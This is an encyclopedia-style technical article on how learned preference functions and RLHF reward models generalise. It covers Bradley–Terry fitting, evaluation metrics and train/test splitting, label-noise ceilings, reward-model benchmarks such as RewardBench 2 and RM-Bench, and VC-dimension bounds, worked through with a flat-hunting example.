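# Generalisation of learned preference functions: predictive accuracy, overfitting and VC dimension

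## What a learned preference function is and what generalisation means for it

A preference function takes two options and returns the one that a person or group prefers. A learned preference function is one that an algorithm fits to examples, rather than one written by hand. The examples are usually pairs of options, each labelled with the option somebody chose. Generalisation is how well the function predicts preferences between pairs that were not among the examples. The subject belongs mainly to machine learning, where it is called preference learning, but decision analysis and economics study closely related problems.

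Fitting a preference function to its training comparisons is often easier than predicting new ones. A sufficiently flexible function can reproduce every training comparison and still predict new ones badly. The training comparisons may have been too few or too noisy, or the new ones may differ in kind. Using the function to select whatever it scores highest creates another problem, because that search tends to find items the function overrates.

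Search engines were an early application of preference learning. A user who clicks on one link and ignores its neighbours gives a rough sign of preference, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims showed how to turn such clicks into noisy comparisons for training (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024, *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*).

Decision analysts work with far fewer comparisons. Multiple-criteria decision aiding is a branch of operations research that helps people choose among options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Few people can state how much of one criterion they would trade for another, but most can judge between two options they know. In UTA, a method from 1982, the decision maker compares a handful of familiar options, and a linear program fits a scoring rule to those judgements as closely as possible. Hüllermeier and Słowiński give the example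 of someone who wants to rank countries by their trend for innovation, using three criteria, but is sure how to order only some of the pairs.

Learned preference functions are most prominently used today to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the language model is then trained further to produce responses that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early recipe as using roughly 100,000 prompts to train the reward model, though the best-known instance used 33,000. Later recipes have many more stages.

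### Scoring options or judging pairs

A value function f, which economists call a utility function, gives each option a number and ranks x above y when f(x) > f(y). The alternative is a function h(x, y) that takes both options as input and returns which one is preferred, or a probability, without scoring either one separately. In *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, Ailon and Mohri (2007) call these the score-based and preference-based settings, respectively.

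The choice between them limits what the function can express. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. No value function can reproduce all three answers, since f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a) is a contradiction. A function that compares pairs directly can fit the whole cycle. Psychologists have often observed such cycles in people, so a cycle in the data may be a real pattern that the function should fit, but it may also be a mistake.

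Judging pairs directly has drawbacks. A classifier that reads x and y together may change its preference when they swap places, although taking the difference h(x, y) − h(y, x) fixes this. Producing a ranked list from cyclic judgements is harder. Finding the order that disagrees with the fewest judgements is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method, so practical systems use approximations. Ailon and Mohri use the QuickSort algorithm with the learned function as its comparison step.

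### Learning a linear value function is classification

The simplest value function is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x, where x lists an option's scores on the criteria and w lists the weights. Preferring x to y then means w·x > w·y, which is the same as

w·(x − y) > 0.

The two options are now represented by one vector, their difference. Each comparison supplies a positive example, x − y, and a negative example, y − x, so learning the weights is the standard problem of finding a flat boundary that separates positives from negatives. The boundary has to pass through the origin because swapping the options must reverse the answer. Any method for training linear classifiers can be used.

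Suppose someone looking for a flat scores each one from 0 to 10 on size and on closeness to work, and has made three comparisons. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, and the weight on size must be positive given these comparisons, so we can set it to 1. The only unknown is then w₂, the weight on closeness.

| Chosen flat | Rejected flat | Difference | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
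| (8, 3) | (4, 5) | (4, −2) | w₂ < 2 |
| (3, 8) | (6, 5) | (−3, 3) | w₂ > 1 |
| (2, 7) | (6, 4) | (−4, 3) | w₂ > 4/3 |

Every w₂ between 4/3 and 2 reproduces all three answers, but the prediction for a fourth pair, (10, 3) against (5, 6), depends on which w₂ is used. With w₂ = 1.5, the larger flat scores higher, 14.5 to 14. With w₂ = 1.9, the smaller flat scores higher, 16.4 to 15.7. The training comparisons give no reason to choose one weight over the other.

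Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that UTA has this weakness, since its linear program returns one of many value functions that fit equally well, and the others may order new options differently. A later method, robust ordinal regression, keeps all of these functions and separates the preferences they agree on from those that hold for only some of them. In the flat example, (5, 6) beats (7, 4) under every admissible weight, while the order of (10, 3) and (5, 6) depends on the weight.

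### The Bradley–Terry model

Real answers are noisy, and a person may answer the same question differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the preference a matter of probability:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. It equals 1/2 when the scores tie and approaches 1 as the first option's score rises further above the second's. A score difference of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.62, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. If the noise in people's answers is Gaussian, the curve has a slightly different shape and the model is called Thurstone–Mosteller. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats the logistic and Gaussian models as special cases of one random-utility model.

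To fit f, the learner minimises the negative log-likelihood of the n training comparisons, with xᵢ standing for the chosen option in each:

L(f) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)).

This is logistic regression on score differences, and reward models for language models commonly use the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends interpreting the model as a local approximation to a messier feedback process.

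Adding a constant to every score does not change the differences between scores, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set it by shifting the scores so that responses written by its human labellers averaged zero. If a language model's responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another need not mean that the first response is better.

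Multiplying the scores, by contrast, changes the loss. The weights (1, 1.5) fit the three flat comparisons with a loss of about 0.33. Doubling them to (2, 3) changes no ranking but cuts the loss to about 0.16, and doubling again cuts it further. When a function can reproduce every training comparison, greater confidence in the same answers keeps lowering the loss, so training pushes the weights up unless something restrains them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that the probabilities are unnecessary if only the order of the true rewards matters, and offers ordinary binary classifiers as another way to learn that order.

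### Training error, true error and the gap

Write ℓ for the label of a comparison and h(x, y) for the function's answer, whether it comes from a pair of scores or from a direct judgement. The training error is the share of the n training comparisons that the function gets wrong:

Ê(h) = (1/n) × (number of i for which h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ ℓᵢ).

In the flat example, the weights (1, 1.2) get the last comparison wrong, so their training error is 1/3. The weights (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.9) both have a training error of zero.

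The true error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new comparison from a distribution D:

E_D(h) = P(h(x, y) ≠ ℓ), with (x, y, ℓ) drawn from D.

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, E_D(h) − Ê(h). Researchers cannot compute the true error directly because the distribution D is unknown, so they estimate it on comparisons held out of training. They most often report the result as pairwise accuracy, the share of those comparisons the function gets right.

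The true error depends on D, the distribution from which the pairs are drawn. Suppose that the flat hunter's real weight on closeness is 1.5, the learned weight is 1.9, and the answers contain no noise. The two weights give different answers only for pairs in which one flat's advantage in size is between 1.5 and 1.9 times the other's advantage in closeness. If 1% of the pairs on the market are like that, the learned function has a true error of 1%. If an estate agent sends only pairs that are hard to choose between, and 40% of them fall in that band, the same function has a true error of 40%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the pairs used to measure it, and a figure from one source of pairs may not hold for another, which is the problem of distribution shift.

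Noise also sets a minimum for the true error. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, even the correct value function disagrees with about 38% of the labels on pairs whose real scores differ by 0.5. Ge and colleagues avoid this minimum by defining error against the order that the true utility gives, rather than against the noisy answers. Their error measures how well the function recovers what the person values, while the ordinary error measures how well it predicts what the person will say next. The two can differ considerably on pairs with similar scores.

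Underfitting occurs when the class of functions H is too limited to represent the preferences. The smallest true error within the class, min E_D(h) over h in H, is then well above E*_D, the smallest that any function could achieve. For example, suppose someone wants either a large flat or a central one, but dislikes compromises. A weighted sum of size and centrality will underfit these preferences however many comparisons it is trained on. An underfitting model usually has a high training error.

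Overfitting is the opposite fault: the function has fitted noise or accidents of the training comparisons. A function h overfits if the class contains some other h′ with

Ê(h) < Ê(h′) but E_D(h) > E_D(h′).

Suppose the flat hunter misreads a listing and clicks the wrong flat. A function flexible enough to fit that click would distort its scores for similar flats and misjudge them later. A less flexible function would get the click wrong but the later flats right. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe the practical task as choosing a class of functions whose complexity suits both the relationship to be learned and the amount of data. One way to measure this complexity is VC dimension, the largest number of comparisons the class can fit under every possible labelling.

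### When there is no answer beforehand

All these definitions take the label ℓ for granted. That is harmless in most of machine learning. Tomorrow's weather does not depend on the forecast, and a disease exists whether or not the doctor diagnoses it. Hüllermeier and Słowiński contrast such prediction with prescription, where the output is a decision, such as a therapy or a hire, and there is no true decision to discover. Defining the true decision as the best one does not help much. Hüllermeier (2021) observes in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* that checking which decision was best would require knowing how the same patient would have fared under every therapy the doctor did not give.

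Preferences can have this character even before anyone acts on them. The decision-aiding tradition that Hüllermeier and Słowiński survey assumes that people have no prior preferences about the options and form them during the process, partly by looking at the model's output from their earlier answers. If the flat hunter dislikes the ranking that follows from three comparisons and takes back the third, the mismatch between function and answer disappears, and the analyst has no fixed label against which to count an error. For this reason, Hüllermeier and Słowiński regard an experimental contest between preference learning and decision aiding as meaningless. They report that decision analysts rely on robustness checks and on whether the person accepts the recommendation.

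Predictive accuracy is still well defined even if people make up their minds on the spot, but its meaning is narrower. It measures how often a function matches the answers that people give under a stated procedure, and that procedure, including the wording of the question and the order of the options, is now part of the distribution D. High accuracy shows that the function predicts responses, but it takes a further argument to show that the responses express anything stable.

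Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this argument applies to much of the data used to train language models. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, or chose differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate. In their analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The same reward model outputs for those prompts could be right under one set of labels and wrong under the other.

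The figure needs careful interpretation because it concerns judgements of harm, where opinions are often unsettled, and because dropping annotators changes whose opinions remain as well as how stable they are. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better than the other. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, which is how the Bradley–Terry model would treat it. They object that the model cannot distinguish this case from one in which the person has no view, or one in which the choice depends on the order in which the responses are shown.

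How much generalisation matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can say what the right answer was. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, in which case there is also a correct answer. Or they may have authority, as a representative panel whose choice settles how the system should behave. In that case there is no correct answer before the panel votes, so accuracy on new comparisons measures only how well the function predicts the panel's choices.

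## How predictive accuracy is measured

For a value function f and n test comparisons, with xᵢ as the chosen option and yᵢ as the rejected one, pairwise accuracy is

Acc = (1/n) × (number of i for which f(xᵢ) > f(yᵢ)).

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Every mistake counts equally, whether the two options were nearly equal or far apart. The preferred option must score strictly higher, so a tie in scores counts as a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) and Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models, both use this rule. Ties are rare when a neural network produces scores with many decimal places, but common when a language model marks responses from 1 to 10. People also declare ties, and researchers often discard those comparisons. *EnGRICH* (2026), which studies reward models that learn from written human critiques, leaves out 10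 tied examples from a test set of 636.

### Comparing whole rankings

Some test sets contain a full ranking instead of separate pairs. Suppose the flat hunter's order of five flats is ABCDE. One learned function returns CABDE and another returns ABECD. Five flats make ten pairs. The first function reverses A–C and B–C, and the second reverses C–E and D–E, so each orders eight pairs correctly and has a pairwise accuracy of 80%.

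The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, which is 2 in both cases. Kendall's tau converts it to a scale from −1, for a reversed ranking, to 1, for an identical one. Suppose there are M pairs, and the rankings agree on S of them and disagree on K. Then tau = (S − K)/M. Without ties S + K = M, and S/M is the pairwise accuracy, so

tau = S/M − (1 − S/M) = 2 × Acc − 1.

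Without ties, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6, and guessing gives a tau of about 0. A tau of 0.5 is the same result as an accuracy of 75%, though it can look worse.

The Spearman distance adds up the squared differences in position:

Σ (position in the true ranking − position in the predicted ranking)².

In CABDE, flat C has moved two places and A and B one place each, which gives a Spearman distance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. In ABECD, E has moved two places and C and D one each, which also gives 6. The order BACED also has a Kendall distance of 2, but its Spearman distance is 4, because squaring makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones.

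Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that both distances treat a mistake at the bottom of a ranking like a mistake at the top. Someone who will visit only two flats, or read only the first page of search results, cares mostly about the top. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) allows for this. The analyst gives each item a gain that reflects its quality, then divides the gain by a number that grows with the item's position:

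DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), where gᵢ is the gain of the item in position i.

Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the true order gives a normalised score, nDCG, with a maximum of 1. If flats A to E have gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the true order has a DCG of 7.32. The ranking CABDE has a DCG of 6.45 and an nDCG of 0.88, and ABECD has a DCG of 7.14 and an nDCG of 0.98. These scores depend partly on the gains the analyst chooses.

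Sometimes the labels only divide the items into two groups, such as relevant and irrelevant documents. The usual measure is then the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of good items that score above a threshold against the share of bad items that do, for every possible threshold. With X drawn at random from the good items and Y from the bad ones, the area under it is

AUC = P(f(X) > f(Y)) + ½ P(f(X) = f(Y)).

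Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, note that on a finite sample AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the proportion of good–bad pairs in the right order. AUC is thus pairwise accuracy over good–bad pairs, with half credit for ties, so the order within each group has no effect. If A and B are the only flats worth visiting, there are six good–bad pairs. The ranking CABDE puts four of them in the right order, and ABECD puts all six in the right order.

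AUC is a less natural measure for reward models because an AUC that pools the responses to every prompt also compares answers to different prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores may differ from prompt to prompt by an arbitrary constant. A reward model could therefore order every test pair correctly and still have a pooled AUC well below 1. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. All ten had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four features, including response length and toxicity, raised the best model's AUC to 0.84.

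Best-of-N accuracy is the share of test cases in which the function gives its highest score to the best of N options. Only the function's top choice matters. If A is the best option, the ranking ABECD counts as a success and CABDE counts as a failure.

| Measure | CABDE | ABECD |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall distance | 2 | 2 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spearman distance | 6 | 6 |
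| nDCG | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| AUC, with A and B as the good items | 0.67 | 1 |
| Picks the best of five | No | Yes |

Best-of-N scores are lower than pairwise scores for the same function. To pick the best of four responses, a reward model has to score the correct response above each of the other three. If it gets each of these comparisons right 90% of the time, its best-of-4 accuracy lies between 70%, when its errors never fall on the same prompt, and 90%, when they always do. Multiplying the probabilities, 0.9³ = 73%, gives only a rough estimate, because the three comparisons share the correct response. For example, a function that guesses at random picks the best of four 25% of the time, not 0.5³ = 12.5%.

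### Log loss and calibration

The measures so far depend only on how the function orders the options. Log loss also depends on the margin, the difference between the two scores. It is the Bradley–Terry training loss computed on test comparisons, the average of −log σ(f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)).

A function that gives every comparison a probability of 50% has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose two other functions each get 80% of comparisons right. If the first has a margin of size 1 on every comparison, its log loss is 0.51. If the second has a margin of size 4 on every comparison, its log loss is 0.82, which is worse than assigning 50% to everything, because each mistake adds about 4 to the total before averaging. At this accuracy, the constant margin size that gives the lowest log loss is 1.39, where the function assigns a probability of 80% to answers that are right 80% of the time.

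This match between probability and frequency is calibration. A function is well calibrated if, among the comparisons to which it assigns a probability of 80%, the preferred option is the predicted one in about 80%. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the test comparisons into bins by the probability that the function gave its own answer, then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean probability in bin b|,

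where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b. The function with margins of 4 claims 98% and achieves 80%, so its error is 0.18. With margins of 1 it claims 73%, and its error is 0.07 in the other direction. Overconfidence is the likelier fault in a flexible function, since training tends to stretch its scores. Dividing all the scores by a constant, fitted on held-out comparisons, can correct it without changing any ranking. But good calibration does not imply useful predictions. If the order of the options is random, a function that answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and cannot rank anything.

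### Dividing the comparisons into training and test sets

All of these measures estimate performance on new comparisons only if the test comparisons were not used to fit the function. In held-out testing, the researcher sets some comparisons aside, fits the function to the rest, and measures accuracy on those set aside. This wastes data when comparisons are scarce. Cross-validation divides the data into k parts and fits the function k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the function on it. The average of the k results describes functions fitted to slightly less data than the final one.

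Cross-validated accuracy is fragile when there are very few comparisons. The three flat comparisons in the previous section required w₂ > 1, w₂ > 4/3 and w₂ < 2. If the first is left out, any weight that fits the other two predicts it correctly. If the second is left out, any weight between 1 and 2 fits, and those below 4/3 predict it wrongly. If the third is left out, any weight above 4/3 fits, and those above 2 predict it wrongly. The cross-validated accuracy could therefore be as low as 1/3 or as high as 1, depending on how the algorithm chooses among weights that fit equally well.

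Comparisons also raise a problem that ordinary classification often avoids, because separate comparisons can share an option, a prompt or a person. Suppose a researcher has compared 100 flats in every possible pair and puts a random fifth of the pairs in the test set. A function that stores one number for each flat, and uses no information about size or location, can score very well. If A beat B and B beat C in training, the stored numbers can rank A above C. But the same function does no better than chance on two flats that were not in the training data. The random split leaks information about every test flat into the training set, so the high score doesn't measure how well the function predicts preferences between new flats.

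The remedy is to divide the data by the thing that will be new when the function is in use.

| Split by | What training and test may still share | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Options, prompts and people | Filling in missing comparisons among known options |
| Item | Prompts and people | Ranking new options for the same people |
| Prompt | People, and the language models that wrote the responses | Judging responses to new requests |
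| Person | Options and prompts | Predicting people who supplied no training data |

The right split depends on the purpose. Splitting by pair suits someone who wants to complete a ranking of a fixed list without asking about every pair. Splitting by item suits the flat hunter, because new flats come on the market every week, but it leaves many pairs out of both the training and test sets. Holding out 20 of 100 flats gives 3,160 pairs for training and 190 for testing. The other 1,600 pairs contain one flat from each group, and the researcher must drop them or report them separately.

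For reward models, all responses to a prompt should, at a minimum, be on the same side of the split. Near-copies of a prompt also have to stay together, which is difficult when training data and benchmarks draw on the same public sources. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of Skywork-Reward, a widely used family of reward models, removed 4,957 pairs from a training set of about 80,000 after finding that they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench. This overlap, roughly 6% of the data, was enough to make the earlier version's benchmark score hard to interpret.

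In its work on InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new labellers. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labellers left out and 72.4% on labellers in the training groups. The loss of about three points is modest, but OpenAI had screened all these labellers and given them the same instructions, so the result does not show how well the models would predict the preferences of people with other backgrounds or instructions.

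### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a perfect split leaves errors in the test labels. Let a be the function's true accuracy, measured against what people really prefer, and suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The function matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

With a = 90% and η = 0.2, the measured accuracy is 72% + 2% = 74%. A perfect function would score 80%. Noise also shrinks the measured differences in accuracy between functions, multiplying them by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, a true difference of five points is measured as three, and a researcher needs nearly three times as many comparisons to detect it.

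The size of η has to be inferred, usually from how often annotators agree. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's original 2022 paper for an agreement rate of only about 63% on HH-RLHF. They add that people still disagree substantially in HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, even after careful filtering. For InstructGPT, the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time.

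The ceiling on a preference function's accuracy is higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, because a perfect function adds no noise of its own. If each annotator is independently wrong with probability η, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 63% implies that η is about 0.25, so a perfect function would match about 75% of individual labels. Agreement of 72.6% implies an η of about 0.16 and a ceiling of about 84%. A reward model can therefore match an annotator more often than another annotator does, even if it has no information that people lack.

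These ceilings assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, but neither assumption holds for real labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels are noisiest when the options are close in value, so a test set of close pairs has a lower ceiling. Annotators may also share a bias, for example towards longer answers. A shared bias raises their agreement without making their labels more accurate, and a function that learns it scores higher than its true accuracy.

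Collecting several labels for each pair reduces independent noise. If three people vote and each is independently wrong with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and a function with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 82%, instead of 74% with one label. Voting does not remove a bias that most annotators share. Some test sets can be used to compare functions directly with people. *EnGRICH* reports leave-one-out human agreement on 1,452 public comparisons from the HREF dataset. Leave-one-out agreement compares each annotator's answers with those of the others, so a person and a reward model can be scored on the same test.

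### Sampling error and repeated testing

A test set is a sample, so its accuracy differs from the true figure by chance. For n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(Acc × (1 − Acc) / n).

An accuracy of 75% on 500 comparisons has a margin of ±3.8 points. Getting it down to ±1 point would take about 7,200 comparisons.

The formula understates the sampling error when comparisons share items or prompts, since a function that misjudges one response is likely to get several of its comparisons wrong. If each prompt supplies k comparisons whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For example, if the 500 comparisons come from 50 prompts, with ten comparisons per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the margin becomes ±6.4 points. Researchers can estimate the sampling error by resampling whole prompts instead of single comparisons.

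Choosing the best of many functions on one test set further inflates the chosen function's score. If 20 functions all have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors on 500 test comparisons, the best of them will score about 78.6% on average, by luck. The best of 100 will score about 80%. Versions of the same model make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. The standard protection is to choose among functions on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

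Nobody can enforce that rule on a public benchmark, because anyone can test on it as often as they like. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared scores on the original RewardBench with scores on its successor, both for reward models they had trained themselves and for models from other developers. The two scores were less closely correlated for the outside models, which might mean that developers had tuned them to the older benchmark. The evidence is indirect, since the outside models also varied more in design and training data. Malik and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting each language model that acted as a judge and reported the better result, which is a small case of selecting on the test set.

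### How reward-model benchmarks are built

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of them from unreleased conversations between users and chatbots, and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Most of the responses come from 20 different models. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give its highest score to the correct one.

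The method of deciding which response is correct varies:

| Domain | Prompts | How Malik and colleagues decided |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether the response was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote over the answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics, then people checked |
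| Focus | 495 | Altered prompts produced off-topic responses |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks on questions with several right answers |

The Ties domain includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Without this second criterion, a model could do well even if it scored "red" so far above "green" that training on its scores would remove harmless variety.

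The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. It measures how often a reward model picks an answer that passed these checks, not how well the model predicts what users like. Malik and colleagues chose correctness because they considered preference labels, whether from people or a language model, to be subjective. This choice should make the labels less noisy, but it leaves out matters of taste. A high score also does not by itself show that a reward model will select good responses or help train a model that produces them.

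The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model still prefers the right answer when the style of the answers varies. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that it has 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are in mathematics and 441 concern safety. For the 129 chat prompts, the makers produced the wrong answer by inserting factual errors into a good one. Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, in different styles, which gives nine comparisons. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes the hard comparisons as those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The nearly 12,000 comparisons are far from independent. For an accuracy of 76%, the margin of error would be ±0.8 points if they were treated as independent, but ±2.3 points if only the prompts were counted.

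RMB is built around everyday uses. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes it as having 25,845 test cases across 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with both pairwise and best-of-N versions. Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In Wang and colleagues' table, the reward model InternLM2-7B scores eight points higher than Starling-RM-34B on RewardBench 2 but five points lower on the pairwise version of RMB.

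### What recent scores mean

The highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, by the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, reported 85.0% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B when it followed a written evaluation procedure and had access to rubrics and checking tools. The same model scored 81.1% with an ordinary prompt. The 0.9-point difference between the 85.0% result and Skywork's score is less than the sampling error on Skywork's average, which is about ±2 points if the Ties score behaves like an accuracy. The sampling error is about ±7 points on the 160 prompts with precise instructions, where Skywork scored 66.3%.

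Scores on RewardBench 2 are typically around 20 points lower than on the original, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign that it is harder. Part of the drop comes from the change from pairwise to best-of-4 comparisons. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small language model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 80.4% on the original and 55.8% on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. If the new prompts were no harder and the model still got 80.4% of pairs right, its best-of-4 accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 80%. The format alone could therefore explain the whole difference, but it may not. An average over RewardBench 2 and a pairwise benchmark is also hard to interpret, because guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the pairwise benchmark.

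A claim to the best score depends on which models are compared. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims better results than all open reward models on the average of the original RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its best model scores 76.1% on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model missing from the comparison, scores 92.8% on RM-Bench according to the table in *Skill-RM*. The proprietary judges in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

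When a language model acts as a judge, its measured accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues pasted evaluation material, including notes specific to each example, directly into the prompt of Qwen3.5-27B, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.9% on RM-Bench but rose from 80.8% to 86.6% on JudgeBench, a test of correctness. The order of the responses can also affect the score. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, has such judges compare each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and averages the two results, so a judge that always prefers the first response scores exactly 50%.

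Researchers have built specialised successors for several areas besides legal questions. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that mix text and images, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long texts, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports, and *RMGAP* (2026) covers generalisation across diverse preferences. A general score cannot replace such tests, as results on IF-RewardBench show. This benchmark tests how well reward models rank responses by whether they follow instructions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list an average Kendall correlation of 0.133 on it for the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 92.8% on RM-Bench. Without ties, that correlation corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 57%.

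## VC dimension and error bounds for learning from comparisons

A held-out test estimates the true error of one function after training. Statistical learning theory instead bounds the true error in advance, using the training error, the number of training comparisons and the capacity of the class of functions. A low training error is good evidence of a low true error only if the class could easily have failed to achieve it. A class that can reproduce any set of answers will fit a careful person's choices and the results of coin tosses equally well, so its fit to the training comparisons is no reason to trust its predictions.

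### Shattering

A set of m different pairs of options can be labelled in 2^m ways, since each pair has two possible labels. A class of preference functions shatters the set if, for every labelling, it contains a function that reproduces it. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set that it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. VC stands for Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published the theory in 1971. Showing that the VC dimension is at least m requires only one set of m pairs that the class shatters, while showing that it is less than m requires a proof that the class shatters no set of that size.

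*An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2018) gives the VC dimension of the class of all strict orders of n items as n − 1. With five flats, take the four pairs A–B, A–C, A–D and A–E. Any labelling of these pairs divides the other four flats into those better than A and those worse than A, and an order that puts the first group above A and the second below it matches the labelling. The argument works for any n − 1 pairs that link all the items without forming a loop (a tree). If an arrow is drawn in each pair from the preferred item to the rejected one, no path along the arrows can return to its starting point, so the items can always be listed with the preferred item in each pair ahead of the rejected one.

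Any set of n pairs among n items contains a loop. For example, adding B–C to the four pairs above creates the loop A–B–C–A. No order reproduces the labels "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" together, so the class cannot shatter this set or, by the same argument, any other set of n pairs.

Counting the possible orders gives a weaker bound. Shattering m pairs requires at least 2^m different orders, and only n! exist, so the VC dimension is at most log₂(n!). For 50 items this bound is 214, compared with 49 from the loop argument. If each pair can be labelled independently, which allows cycles, all 1,225 pairs of 50 items can be shattered, so requiring a consistent order reduces the VC dimension to 49.

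### Linear value functions

Linear value functions on d features have VC dimension d. The class shatters a set of d pairs if the options in the first pair differ only on the first feature, those in the second pair only on the second feature, and so on. Each pair's label then depends only on the sign of the corresponding weight, and the weights can have any combination of signs.

For the upper limit, take any d + 1 pairs and write v₁, …, v_{d+1} for their difference vectors. In d dimensions, d + 1 vectors are always linearly dependent, so there are numbers a₁, …, a_{d+1}, not all zero, with

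a₁v₁ + … + a_{d+1}v_{d+1} = 0.

No weights w can reproduce a labelling that requires w·vᵢ to have the same sign as aᵢ wherever aᵢ is not zero. If some w did, every non-zero term in the sum of aᵢ(w·vᵢ) would be positive, but the sum equals w·0 = 0.

The flat hunter's three comparisons had the differences (4, −2), (−3, 3) and (−4, 3). They satisfy

3 × (4, −2) − 4 × (−3, 3) + 6 × (−4, 3) = (0, 0),

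so no weights can favour the chosen flat in the first and last comparisons and the rejected flat in the middle one. Someone who answered that way would refuse to give up three points of size for three of closeness, but would give up four points of size for the same three. Of the eight labellings, two features can reproduce six.

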